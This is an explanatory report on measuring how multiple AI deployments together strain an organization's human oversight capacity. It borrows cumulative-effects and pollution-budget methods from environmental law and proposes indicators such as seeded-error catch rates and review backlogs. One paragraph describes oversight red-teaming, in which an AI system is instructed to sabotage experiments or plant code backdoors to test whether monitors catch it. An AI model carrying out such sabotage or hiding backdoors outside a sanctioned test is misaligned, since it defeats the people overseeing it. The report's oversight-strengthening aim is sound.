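# Measuring how many AI deployments together affect an organization's capacity for human oversight

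## The problem and the two methods borrowed from environmental regulation

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to understand what AI systems produce and to step in when the output is wrong. Organizations usually approve AI systems one at a time, judging each by its own risks. But the same few people may check the outputs of many systems, and organizations that approve a system this way overlook the checking that the others already need. Environmental regulators faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when agencies that handled many permit applications realized that they had to consider neighboring projects together. Two of their methods might carry over to AI oversight. Cumulative effects assessment is a study of how past, present and foreseeable actions together affect something worth protecting. The total maximum daily load, or TMDL, is the largest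 amount of one pollutant that a water body can receive and still meet its quality standard, with a share of that amount for each source. Both methods are established in environmental regulation, but applying them to the people who check AI is an analogy, and it may fail at some points.

### Four tools and one team

Suppose an insurer has six people who handle household claims, and each can spend an hour a day checking the work of AI tools. The team has 360 reviewer-minutes a day. Over a year the insurer introduces four tools, and a risk committee looks at each one as it arrives.

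| Tool, in order of arrival | Outputs per day | Minutes per check | Reviewer-minutes per day | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies to claimants | 150 | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| Reads repair invoices | 120 | 0.75 | 90 | 240 |
| Summarizes damage reports | 40 | 2.5 | 100 | 340 |
| Translates letters | 20 | 4 | 80 | 420 |

The committee reasonably rates every tool low-risk, because a person checks every output and even the most demanding tool takes less than half of the team's time. But adding the fourth tool leaves the team an hour short each day. The reviewers will skip some outputs, read faster, or let claims wait, and nobody on the committee will know which. The shortfall comes from the tools' combined work. The translation tool, added last, sends the team the least work of the four, and any of the others would also have taken the total past 360 if it had come last.

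Each of the four is a deployment, meaning one AI system in one use. Drafting and translating would be two deployments even if the insurer ran both on the same language model, because checking a translation takes a different skill from checking a letter about a burst pipe. A deployment's review load is the checking work it creates for people.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the other basic terms. The paper examines what happens to oversight inside AI companies as AI takes over more of the research and development. It says people have oversight of that process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing outputs for errors. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, and it includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and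 the oversight gap is the difference between that and the oversight people achieve.

Chan and colleagues define oversight capacity and oversight demand for AI research and development. An insurer or a hospital needs wider definitions, which are not in their paper. In this wider sense, oversight capacity is an organization's ability to understand and check what its AI systems produce, including the staff time, skill, tools and authority to do so. Oversight demand is the amount of checking that the outputs of all its deployments need.

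The gap depends on what people do, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, cost or negligence can lead an organization to forgo checks that it has the means to make. The insurer's demand is 420 minutes and its capacity is 360. If phone calls keep interrupting the team and it spends only 300 minutes on checking, the gap is 120 minutes. More staff would supply the 60 minutes the team lacks, but the 60 minutes it has and spends elsewhere are a matter for whoever sets its priorities. Minutes are also a crude measure of capacity, because an hour from someone who cannot read the original letter adds little to the check on a translation.

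A new deployment can also raise capacity. Chan and colleagues note that automating AI research may free people to spend more time on oversight, and that AI systems leave extensive logs that make their work easier to audit. But AI systems also produce more work to review in the same time, and people who no longer do a task themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. The net effect depends partly on management. The insurer's drafting tool saves the team writing time. If the insurer lets the team keep that time, it may more than cover the 150 minutes of checking. If the insurer instead cuts one of the six posts, capacity falls to 300 minutes just as demand rises.

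### Rules that take one system at a time

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most detailed legislation on the subject, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these are unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none, and most AI systems pose limited to no risk. The demanding rules apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that must pass a third-party assessment, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring.

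Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) defines this as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider, broadly the company that puts the system on the market, makes the assessment itself, under the supervision of national authorities. This works for judging a product, but a provider cannot know how many other tools its customer's staff already check, so the classification cannot take that number into account.

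Even systems in the Annex III areas can fall outside the high-risk class. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's edition of the 2024 text, exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm and is meant only to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or do a preparatory task. A system that profiles people never qualifies. A recruitment department could run one tool that reformats application forms and another that tidies the wording of finished interview notes. Both would be exempt, and the same recruiters would have to read the outputs of both. The exemption for pattern detection covers tools that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review", so such a tool may be exempt partly because somebody is expected to check it. When one team has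 to check several such tools, each added tool weakens the case for calling any of them low-risk.

The draft guidelines contain a partial exception to one-by-one classification. The law firm Arthur Cox summarizes them as treating several AI systems as one system when their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that feed data to a decision-making system. The exception covers tools that work on the same decision, but the insurer's invoice reader and its translator may never handle the same claim, even though the same people check both.

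*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output, override it and stop the system. These requirements all refer to "the high-risk AI system", in the singular. The oversight measures must also be commensurate with the system's "context of use". A lawyer might argue that this context includes an overloaded review desk, but the wording doesn't mention other systems. The article specifies an amount of human labor in only one case. Before anyone acts on a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must verify it separately, except where the law treats this as disproportionate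 for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* (2024) also requires an organization that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could well include time. The same article lets deployers organize their own resources, so a company that names one capable person to oversee ten systems appears to have met the duty for all ten. Neither article imposes any duty for the low-risk tools in the insurer's office.

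None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended them in July 2026, and its reasons included late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, now puts the start at 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

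The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Most of the framework's guidance on mapping and measuring risk concerns a particular AI system in its context. It does recommend that organizations keep an inventory of their AI systems. Any combined assessment would have to start with such an inventory, but an inventory does not total the hours of human oversight the systems require.

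Research on oversight also often considers one AI system at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to mitigate risks "in the use of an AI system for a specific task". Its framework includes time and resources among the organizational factors that make oversight work. In its example of a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the time available for reviewing outputs is one component of the oversight arrangement. This is enough for a radiology department with one such tool, but if the department has five, all five arrangements could count the same afternoon of a senior radiologist's time. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Double counting reviewers' time can easily lead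 to this situation.

### Cumulative effects assessment

Permit agencies had made a comparable error with land and water. *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management*, an introduction from the International Association for Impact Assessment, traces the practice of assessing cumulative effects to the early 1970s and its first mention in American guidance to 1973. In 1979 the US Council on Environmental Quality defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever undertakes them. Under this definition, such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over time". The insurer's four approvals fit that description closely. Court challenges in the United States often depended on the lack of a settled procedure, and American and Canadian authorities published step-by-step guidance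 only in the late 1990s.

IAIA condenses national procedures into six steps. A new dam on a salmon river can illustrate them for environmental regulation, and the insurer's translation tool can do the same for AI deployments.

1. **Choose the valued components.** These are the things whose condition the study will follow, and the assessors work out what the new project would do to each. On the river the component is the salmon population. For the insurer it is the claims team's oversight capacity.
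2. **List the other actions.** The assessors set boundaries in space and time, and identify everything within them that affects the same component: older dams, farms, a road that already has its funding. The insurer would list its three earlier tools and any it has on order.
3. **Establish condition and trend.** They collect data on the component's past and present state and compare it with any threshold or standard that exists. The insurer would want to know how many errors its reviewers catch today, and how many they caught before the first tool arrived.
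4. **Analyze the combined effect.** The methods run from checklists and matrices to diagrams that trace how several pressures reach one component, and on to quantitative models. Where the data are too thin for prediction, IAIA still considers it valuable to identify the direction of change.
5. **Judge significance.** Assessors weigh the effect against the law, conservation priorities, risk, controversy and human values. This is a judgment, and two competent teams could differ.
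6. **Manage.** The remedies address both the new project's contribution and the combined effect. Where many parties contribute, they may have to act jointly, and monitor the results and adjust as they go.

An insurer has one advantage over a river authority at the last step. It owns the whole claims department and can, in principle, change any of the four deployments, whereas the parties that share a river may be separate companies with no common superior.

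### The total maximum daily load

The TMDL comes from the US Clean Water Act and starts from damage that has already occurred. States first identify the waters that do not meet their quality standards. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Developing Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* explains that, for each pollutant responsible, the state then calculates the total load the water body can assimilate. It divides this load between point sources, which are identifiable outlets such as a factory pipe, and nonpoint sources, such as runoff from fields. The calculation must account for seasonal variation, and it includes a margin of safety because the model of the water body is never exact. For the claims team, the total load would be a number of reviewer-minutes per day, with some held in reserve and the rest divided among the deployments.

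A cumulative effects assessment is a study that informs a decision, while a TMDL is a numerical budget. The study can cover several pressures of different kinds and use evidence that shows only the direction of change. It can also show that the combined effect is serious without specifying who must cut back. The budget does specify this, but it requires a standard, a single unit and a defensible figure for how much the receiving water can take. An organization would naturally carry out the study when someone proposes a new deployment, and would draw up the budget once checking had fallen below an acceptable level.

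The study suits current measurement methods better than the ceiling does. Chan and colleagues, who propose fourteen metrics for AI research and its oversight, track changes in oversight demand rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much safety is worth how much cost. An assessor can use the same approach to find out whether the claims team's position is getting worse. Setting a ceiling requires choosing an absolute level, so somebody has to decide how many missed errors the organization will tolerate.

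### Low-risk AI as a contaminant

In *The silent accumulation*, Vladimír Šucha (2026) of the European University Institute applies environmental thinking to low-risk AI, but with the aim of protecting people's minds rather than an organization's capacity for oversight. Šucha treats AI systems that fall below the thresholds of laws like the AI Act as contaminants of the mental environment. A single recommendation engine or writing assistant has little effect on anyone, Šucha argues, but years of exposure to dozens of them may wear down attention, emotional self-regulation, social ties, independent decision-making and the sense of identity. The comparison is with lead, which regulators once accepted at low levels and for which no safe level in children's blood is now known. Šucha also argues that regulators evaluate systems individually and miss their combined effects, a problem the insurer's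 case illustrates.

The most useful part here is the distinction between three ways effects can accumulate. In additive accumulation, the total is the sum of the separate exposures. In synergistic accumulation, the exposures amplify one another, so the total exceeds the sum. In threshold accumulation, little happens until exposure reaches a critical level, and then the effect is abrupt. For the claims team, each would produce a different pattern as the four tools arrive. If the effect is additive, the reviewers' performance declines a little with each tool. If it is synergistic, the later tools do more harm than the minutes they take up would suggest, perhaps because switching between drafts, invoices and translations is itself tiring. If there is a threshold, the first three tools may have no visible effect, and a committee that examined the record after each one would find no reason in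 it to reject the fourth.

Šucha also proposes a form of cumulative impact assessment, which would extend an existing method for auditing single algorithms. Developers would map which other AI systems their users already encounter, model the effects over time, and assess whether the new system might push a population past a critical level of exposure. Šucha wants the assessments to remain open to revision because the systems keep changing.

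The article is theoretical and reports no new data. Šucha separates earlier findings from speculation and names results that would count against each hypothesis. The evidence is strongest for dependence in decision-making, where studies have linked the use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory and found that more automation reduces people's sense of being in control. Those findings concern particular technologies, and extending them to a combined effect of many AI systems is conjecture. Šucha also concedes that people use technology knowingly and can change how they use it, unlike with lead in the water supply.

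Two differences limit what an organization can take from this. Šucha's subject is the mental capacities of whole populations over years or decades, with special concern for children, and the indicators are correspondingly broad: attention tests, social surveys, and scales of emotional regulation. An insurer needs to know whether six adults will catch a wrong figure in an invoice on a particular day. Accumulation also works differently. Lead stays in the body, but most of a review load ends with the day's checking, and the team has another 360 minutes the next morning. Only some of the harm carries over to the next day, such as a backlog or the loss of skill in people who have stopped doing the work themselves. The loss of skill is close to what Šucha describes, and a daily count of minutes would not detect it.

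## How to measure an organization's capacity to check AI outputs

Oversight capacity has no natural unit of measurement, and a team may have plenty of time but little skill, or the reverse. An ordinary organization can collect four kinds of indicator: how much time reviewers have and spend, the share of errors they catch, the backlog of unchecked outputs, and how well reviewers do the work without AI. This selection is a proposal, not an established standard, although parts of it have precedents in airport security and software development.

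All four describe how much checking an organization can do. Whether that is enough depends on how much checking its AI deployments require, which the organization can estimate one deployment at a time.

### Estimating the demand from one deployment

The estimate is the number of outputs per day times the share that need review times the minutes per review. The insurer's invoice reader creates 90 reviewer-minutes a day because the team checks every invoice. If only a quarter of them needed checking, the figure would fall to 22.5 minutes, provided that each check still took 45 seconds. Each check would probably take longer, because the invoices selected for review would tend to be the difficult ones.

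System logs supply the number of outputs, and the insurer should look at the week after a storm as well as the average week. The minutes per check have to come from timing people who check carefully. If the insurer timed reviewers who already rush under pressure, an overloaded desk would appear adequately staffed. Checking time also depends on the judgment required. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives the example of a photograph that a system has labeled as showing a person driving. Confirming the label takes less time than deciding whether the photograph shows a traffic offense.

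The share that needs review is the hardest of the three to establish. One source is the organization's own rules. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies keep permission lists, which record what each AI system may do and what level of human approval each action requires. They rate this as moderately to highly feasible, since a company that deploys AI agents must make these decisions anyway and only has to write them down. But they warn that managers may grant exceptions freely and that approval may be perfunctory. The rules can also change without any change in the need for review. If the insurer stops requiring approval for invoices under €500, its review load falls immediately, but the invoices contain as many errors as before. Chan and colleagues therefore treat permission to take significant actions without review as a sign that oversight demand may be higher. The share should depend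 on how often a tool is wrong and how serious its errors are, and the current rules may reflect neither.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this share can differ between tools that look equally good. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions from clinical audits, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the patient's record and gave a verdict, with its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts at or above a confidence threshold would be accepted without review, and a clinician would check the rest. On half of the cases, the researchers looked for the threshold that required the least review while beating the reliability target by five percentage points. They then tested the same threshold on the other half, where it qualified only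 if a cautious statistical estimate of reliability still cleared the target.

Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. For a hospital with 100 cases a day and five minutes per review, that would be 196 reviewer-minutes a day against 148. The difference depends on how well an agent's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Scale AI's *Introducing READY*, a summary of the research, describes this as a different skill from accuracy, and the two were essentially uncorrelated across the 16 agents. Google's Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so no confidence threshold could have sent most of those cases to a clinician without sending every case. An organization therefore can't work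 out the share of cases that need review from a vendor's accuracy figure, and would have to test the tool on its own cases.

The method also depends on an assumption about the reviewers. If *c* is the share of cases that go through unreviewed, *a* the accuracy among them, and *h* the probability that human review resolves one of the remaining cases correctly, then

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

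No clinician reviewed the escalated cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of them (*h* = 90%), and their headline results hold only if that is true. If a tool passes 70% of cases unreviewed and is right in 80% of those, the combined reliability is 83% when *h* is 90%. It drops to 74% if reviewers resolve only 60% of the cases they receive, even though they review the same number. The method can calculate the lowest value of *h* at which a tool still qualifies, and an organization can check whether its reviewers reach it. But the formula has no term for the work that other deployments send to the same clinicians. Two tools could each qualify on the assumption that reviewers succeed 90% of the time, but together give them too much work to maintain that rate.

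### Time available and time spent

The first indicator needs a staff roster, which gives the minutes available, and time stamps from the software people use for checking. The insurer's four tools produce 330 outputs a day, and the planned 420 minutes of checking would allow an average of 76 seconds each. If the team spends only 300 minutes and still clears every output, the average falls to 55 seconds. An organization can detect a drop like this with almost no extra work.

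Chan and colleagues describe a more ambitious version for AI researchers. Software, possibly itself using AI, would sort what is on a researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, running experiments and reviewing AI outputs, and the company would report the share of time spent on each. They rate the feasibility as moderate, with employees' privacy as a major obstacle. They also note that the measure misses how much mental effort people put into that time and any thinking they do away from the screen. The time stamps in a claims office have similar faults, since an output may stay open for four minutes while the reviewer is on the phone.

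Evidence from software development suggests that reviewers can give each item less attention while the review rate holds steady. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared code changes in open-source projects at 224 organizations in early 2024 with those in the three quarters to June 2026. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the later period. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share that somebody other than the author formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. But human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate on those changes, and to 36% of that rate on changes with detected AI use.

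Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention, and the data support little more than that. Cleaner code, or longer and more repetitive code, could also attract fewer comments per line. They caution that neither stable nor changing figures on such proxies prove whether people still understand the work. Time per item is also best used as a prompt to look more closely.

### The ambiguity of approval and override rates

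Many organizations already know how often reviewers accept or reject an AI output, but this rate alone doesn't show how carefully the reviewers check. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. The officers may have examined each case and agreed, or they may have rarely questioned the system.

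A reviewer who overrides an output may have caught a faulty one or rejected a sound one by mistake. The three imaginary teams below each review 1,000 outputs and override 50.

| Team | Faulty outputs | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Catch rate | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 200 | 50 | 0 | 25% | 150 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 40 |

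All three have an override rate of 5%. Team A does its job perfectly, team B misses most of a bad tool's errors, and team C mostly overrides correct outputs. A high rate is no more informative. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that people who trust a system too little, or their own judgment too much, override accurate outputs. Trends are ambiguous too, because the rate can fall when a tool improves or when its reviewers stop checking. To interpret the rate, an organization must know how many of the outputs were faulty, which it doesn't know in ordinary operation.

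### Catch rates from seeded-error tests

A seeded-error test avoids this problem by planting the errors. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model for AI oversight. While an operator screens bags by X-ray, the software inserts realistic images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately reports each hit or miss to the operator. The EDPS values it mainly for keeping operators alert, but the hits and misses can also be used to calculate a catch rate.

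The insurer could copy the design. Somebody who knows the work takes outputs that the team has already verified and puts one error into each, such as two swapped digits in a repair total or a missing "not" in a translated letter. The software mixes these into the normal queue, records what the reviewer decides, and withdraws the altered output before it reaches a claimant. The catch rate is the number of planted errors that reviewers reject, divided by the number planted. The insurer must also count how many correct outputs reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

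The test needs a fair number of planted errors to be precise. If reviewers catch 30 out of 40, the estimate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. With 300 out of 400, the range narrows to about 71% to 79%. A small team might need months to collect results for that many errors, particularly if it wants separate figures for invoices and translations. Each planted error also takes up review time that the organization is trying to protect.

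The result also depends on which errors the designers think of. A team that catches nine in ten swapped digits may still miss the omission of a crucial sentence from a fluent summary. Reviewers will learn to recognize planted errors that look artificial, and planting errors much more often than real ones occur may change how closely reviewers look. The catch rate therefore applies to the kinds of error and the conditions tested, and the organization should keep both constant when comparing quarters.

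Chan and colleagues propose a related test for AI companies, called oversight red-teaming. A company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or hide backdoors in code, then measures what percentage of these attempts its oversight catches. They rate the test's feasibility as low to moderate. The test has to run in a sealed copy of the company's working environment to prevent real damage, which makes it less realistic. An insurer that plants a wrong total in a live queue risks much less damage and can test its reviewers in their normal conditions.

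An organization can also estimate the catch rate from real errors. Chan and colleagues propose oversight effectiveness retrospectives, in which a company randomly samples its AI-generated outputs and records what kind of human review each received, which defects emerged later, how severe they were and when they were found. It then compares defect rates between levels of review. This method needs no artificial errors, but Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as only low to moderate, because people may disagree about what counts as a defect and many outputs mix human and AI work. They judge it to take the most effort of the metrics they recommend for tracking effects on oversight, and they place time allocation and permission lists among the easiest to start with. Those two metrics, however, don't directly measure whether reviewers catch errors.

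Retrospectives tend to overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch. If the insurer's team finds 30 errors during review and customers report 10 more, the apparent catch rate is 75%. But if another 20 errors are never found, the true rate is 50%. Comparisons between levels of review can make thorough review look less effective than it is, since organizations often reserve it for the riskiest outputs, which may contain more defects to begin with.

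Having two reviewers independently examine the same outputs can reduce the first problem. The EDPS recommends this arrangement too, though to limit individual bias. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, which suggests a catch rate of two thirds. The first reviewer's 20 errors would then be two thirds of a total of about 30, including 5 that neither reviewer found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations from two successive catches. The calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to spot, so it will overestimate the catch rate if some are so well hidden that both reviewers miss them.

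### Backlog and waiting time

The third indicator is the backlog of unfinished review work. Measuring it requires recording when each output arrived for review and when somebody finished with it. If the insurer's team falls 120 minutes short every day, the backlog after five working days is 600 minutes, or two days' work at the team's actual 300 minutes a day. A new letter joining the end of the queue will wait about two days. Unlike a catch rate, the backlog takes almost no effort to measure, and it shows a shortage of time within days.

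But a backlog forms only if reviewers keep up their standard. If they read faster instead, waiting times stay short while the quality of checking falls, and a dashboard that shows only the queue will miss the decline. Management targets can cause this. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, which compared tax data with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where they differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but investigators found that many processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

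A backlog may also rise for harmless reasons, such as a holiday, or for good ones, such as a reviewer following up a suspicious pattern. Average waiting times hide how waits are distributed across cases. A two-day wait hardly matters for a routine acknowledgement but may be serious for a family that needs emergency accommodation. Some deployments never produce a backlog because people review only a sample of outputs, after the outputs have taken effect. The EDPS warns that with such sampling, reviewers may find harm too late to prevent it and may never notice errors outside the sample. For these deployments, the time it takes to discover an error is a more useful measure than the length of the queue.

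### Skill without AI

Reviewers can recognize a wrong answer more reliably if they could have produced the right one. To measure this ability, the insurer could periodically give its team past claims with a settled outcome, hide the AI's suggestion, and compare their decisions with the known result. An easier method is to have reviewers record their own judgment during live work before they see the AI output. The EDPS suggests this order for radiology and other tasks without time pressure, because it makes people think for themselves. It also gives the organization a continuous record of what its staff can do unaided, but reviews take longer.

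Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination for work that has no short answer. Independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, at short notice so that they can't cram. For each important aspect, including the design, implementation and results, at least one team member must be able to answer questions. The team does not have to explain why the underlying model behaves as it does, which nobody in the industry can fully explain. A team that fails must show that it understands the work before any release that depends on that work can go ahead. The proposal has not been tested in practice, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading criteria as immature.

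Small samples limit this kind of test as well. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if staff would fail a quarter of all audits, nine randomly chosen audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If staff would fail only one in twenty, the same chance requires 45 audits. An organization that runs a handful of tests a year will notice a collapse in skill but not the early stages of a decline.

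Reviewers who perform well unaided may still review AI outputs poorly. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among experienced radiologists as well as novices. Measuring how much reviewers contribute in practice therefore requires testing them with the AI output in front of them. The unaided score is still useful for diagnosis. If the catch rate falls while unaided skill holds steady, the organization should look at time pressure or excessive trust before it pays for retraining.

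### When review fails despite enough time

The measurements so far assume that people can oversee AI if they have the time and the skill. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, has long disputed this. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule", but Green adds that people may simply not be good at the decisions in question. Sterz and colleagues, summarizing Green's earlier analysis of 41 policy documents and the wider criticism, report that people rely on automated outputs too much or too little, that training and displays of confidence help inconsistently, and that a human reviewer may serve mainly to legitimize a defective system. Green concludes that institutions should have evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring that oversight.

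If the criticism is right, it undermines the idea of a combined assessment, because protecting a team from a fifth AI tool would do little good if the team's checks on the first four achieve nothing.

The EDPS gives examples in which something other than time was missing. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardize grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Advisers in Polish job centers could formally override a system that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The advisers were also overworked, so more time might have helped a little. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others with recommendations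 from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. The EDPS concludes that an organization's culture or strategy can undermine oversight, and more time for review would not fix that.

Two commentaries from 2026 repeat the warning, offering arguments rather than new data. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that organizations can keep nominal oversight while losing the capacity to scrutinize what machines recommend. It says that repeated satisfactory use leads people to rely on a tool more than is warranted, and that failures are too rare to correct this. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) questions US policymakers' use of human review as the default safeguard. Sterz and colleagues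 acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. In some documented cases, operators identified the errors of automated systems, and some system designs have improved joint human-machine decisions.

The best reply to the critics is to accept their standard and measure errors caught instead of reviews performed. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. If a department reviews every output but catches only 10% of the errors planted in a seeded-error test, its oversight is nominal. The organization can then stop counting those reviews as protection, and either redesign the work or withdraw the tool. The test results meet Green's demand for evidence, at least for that organization and the errors it tested.

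Planting errors to test reviewers works less well where there is no agreed right answer. A wrong repair total is easy to plant, but an unfair hiring recommendation is harder because competent people may disagree about whether it is unfair. Catching an error also doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects it. For example, a job adviser may spot a misclassification but not be allowed to change it. A thorough test would therefore follow each planted error to the point where the output would have been used, and count the error as stopped only if the correction was still in place.

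Even a reliable catch rate doesn't show why reviewers miss errors. Sterz and colleagues say an effective overseer needs four things: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and intentions that fit the role. A failure of any of the last three could lower the catch rate, and a heavy review load is only one possible cause. To find out whether the load is responsible, the insurer would have to plant comparable errors on quiet and busy days and compare the catch rates.

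## How separate deployments wear down checking capacity together

If the insurer's reviewers catch fewer errors on busy days, its four tools may be wearing them down in several ways at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the overall condition "oversight saturation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report covers organizations that run many AI agents, which can act faster than people can review them. Each additional agent adds to the volume. Reviewers come to trust the outputs too much, approve by reflex, disengage, and may eventually lose the knowledge the job requires. Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on long before anyone notices a failure.

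Their report is a framework and contains no measurements of its own, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Deployments can wear down checking capacity in five ways: competition for time, fatigue from repeated prompts, lower vigilance when errors are rare, loss of skill through disuse, and fewer staff who know the work. It helps to consider these separately, since more staff will shorten a queue but won't make anyone more alert to an error that turns up once a month.

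### Competition for time

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes outputs in the order they arrive. If the reviewer can complete μ checks an hour, and λ outputs arrive in an average hour, then

mean time from arrival to completed check = 1/(μ − λ).

Suppose the reviewer can do 10 checks an hour. With 8 arrivals an hour, an output takes 30 minutes on average to get through review. With 8.5 it takes 40 minutes, with 9 it takes an hour, and with 9.5 it takes two hours. Each step adds only one output every two hours, but the added delay grows from 10 minutes to 20 and then 60 as the reviewer's spare capacity shrinks. At 10 arrivals an hour the formula no longer applies, because the queue never settles at any length.

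Suppose three tools each send this reviewer 3 outputs an hour. With only one tool running, the average time is just under 9 minutes. With two it is 15 minutes, and with all three it is an hour. A committee that tested each tool by itself would measure just under 9 minutes each time.

Queues form below full capacity because the work is irregular. The formula assumes that outputs arrive at random and that checks vary widely in length. If outputs arrived at even intervals and every check took six minutes, nobody would wait until arrivals exceeded 10 an hour. A real desk is usually somewhere in between, so the insurer could shorten the queue without hiring anyone, for instance by holding routine translations for a quiet afternoon. But tools that are busy at the same time lengthen the queue. After a storm, the tools that read invoices, summarize damage and draft replies would all produce more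 work to check in the same week.

The formula also assumes that reviewers keep the same pace and standard however long the queue gets, but evidence from hospitals suggests they don't. The economist Handel and coauthors compared emergency physicians with themselves under different cognitive loads. For the same kind of patient, physicians admitted 28% more patients when their load was in the highest tenth than when it was in the lowest. They also ordered more tests in total under higher load, but fewer of the uncommon, targeted ones. Overloaded physicians fell back on common tests and on admission, which is the cautious choice in an emergency department. In a claims office, the easy choice is probably to approve, but that depends on how much trouble a rejection causes the reviewer.

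Sometimes the people responsible for a review queue close it. In January 2026 the open-source project cURL ended its rewards for reported security flaws, after AI-generated reports had used up its reviewers' attention and yielded nothing useful. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) mentions the case in a study of how AI redistributes work among programmers. The people sending the reports had little reason to consider how many others were doing the same.

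### Field data from software projects

Software projects keep unusually good records of who checked what. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change in a pull request, other people can comment on it, and somebody merges it into the project. Many agents and contributors share the same few maintainers, so software projects are a reasonable place to look for signs that reviewers are being worn down, but the results so far conflict.

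*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest, so a person recorded a review on only about 16% of the total. The share that people reviewed is probably higher, since a maintainer can read a change without writing anything.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual figure for changes written by people. They point out that Yu and colleagues found the opposite trend among individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time. The findings could both be right, since a project may start to require review of every change while each reviewer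 gives each change less thought.

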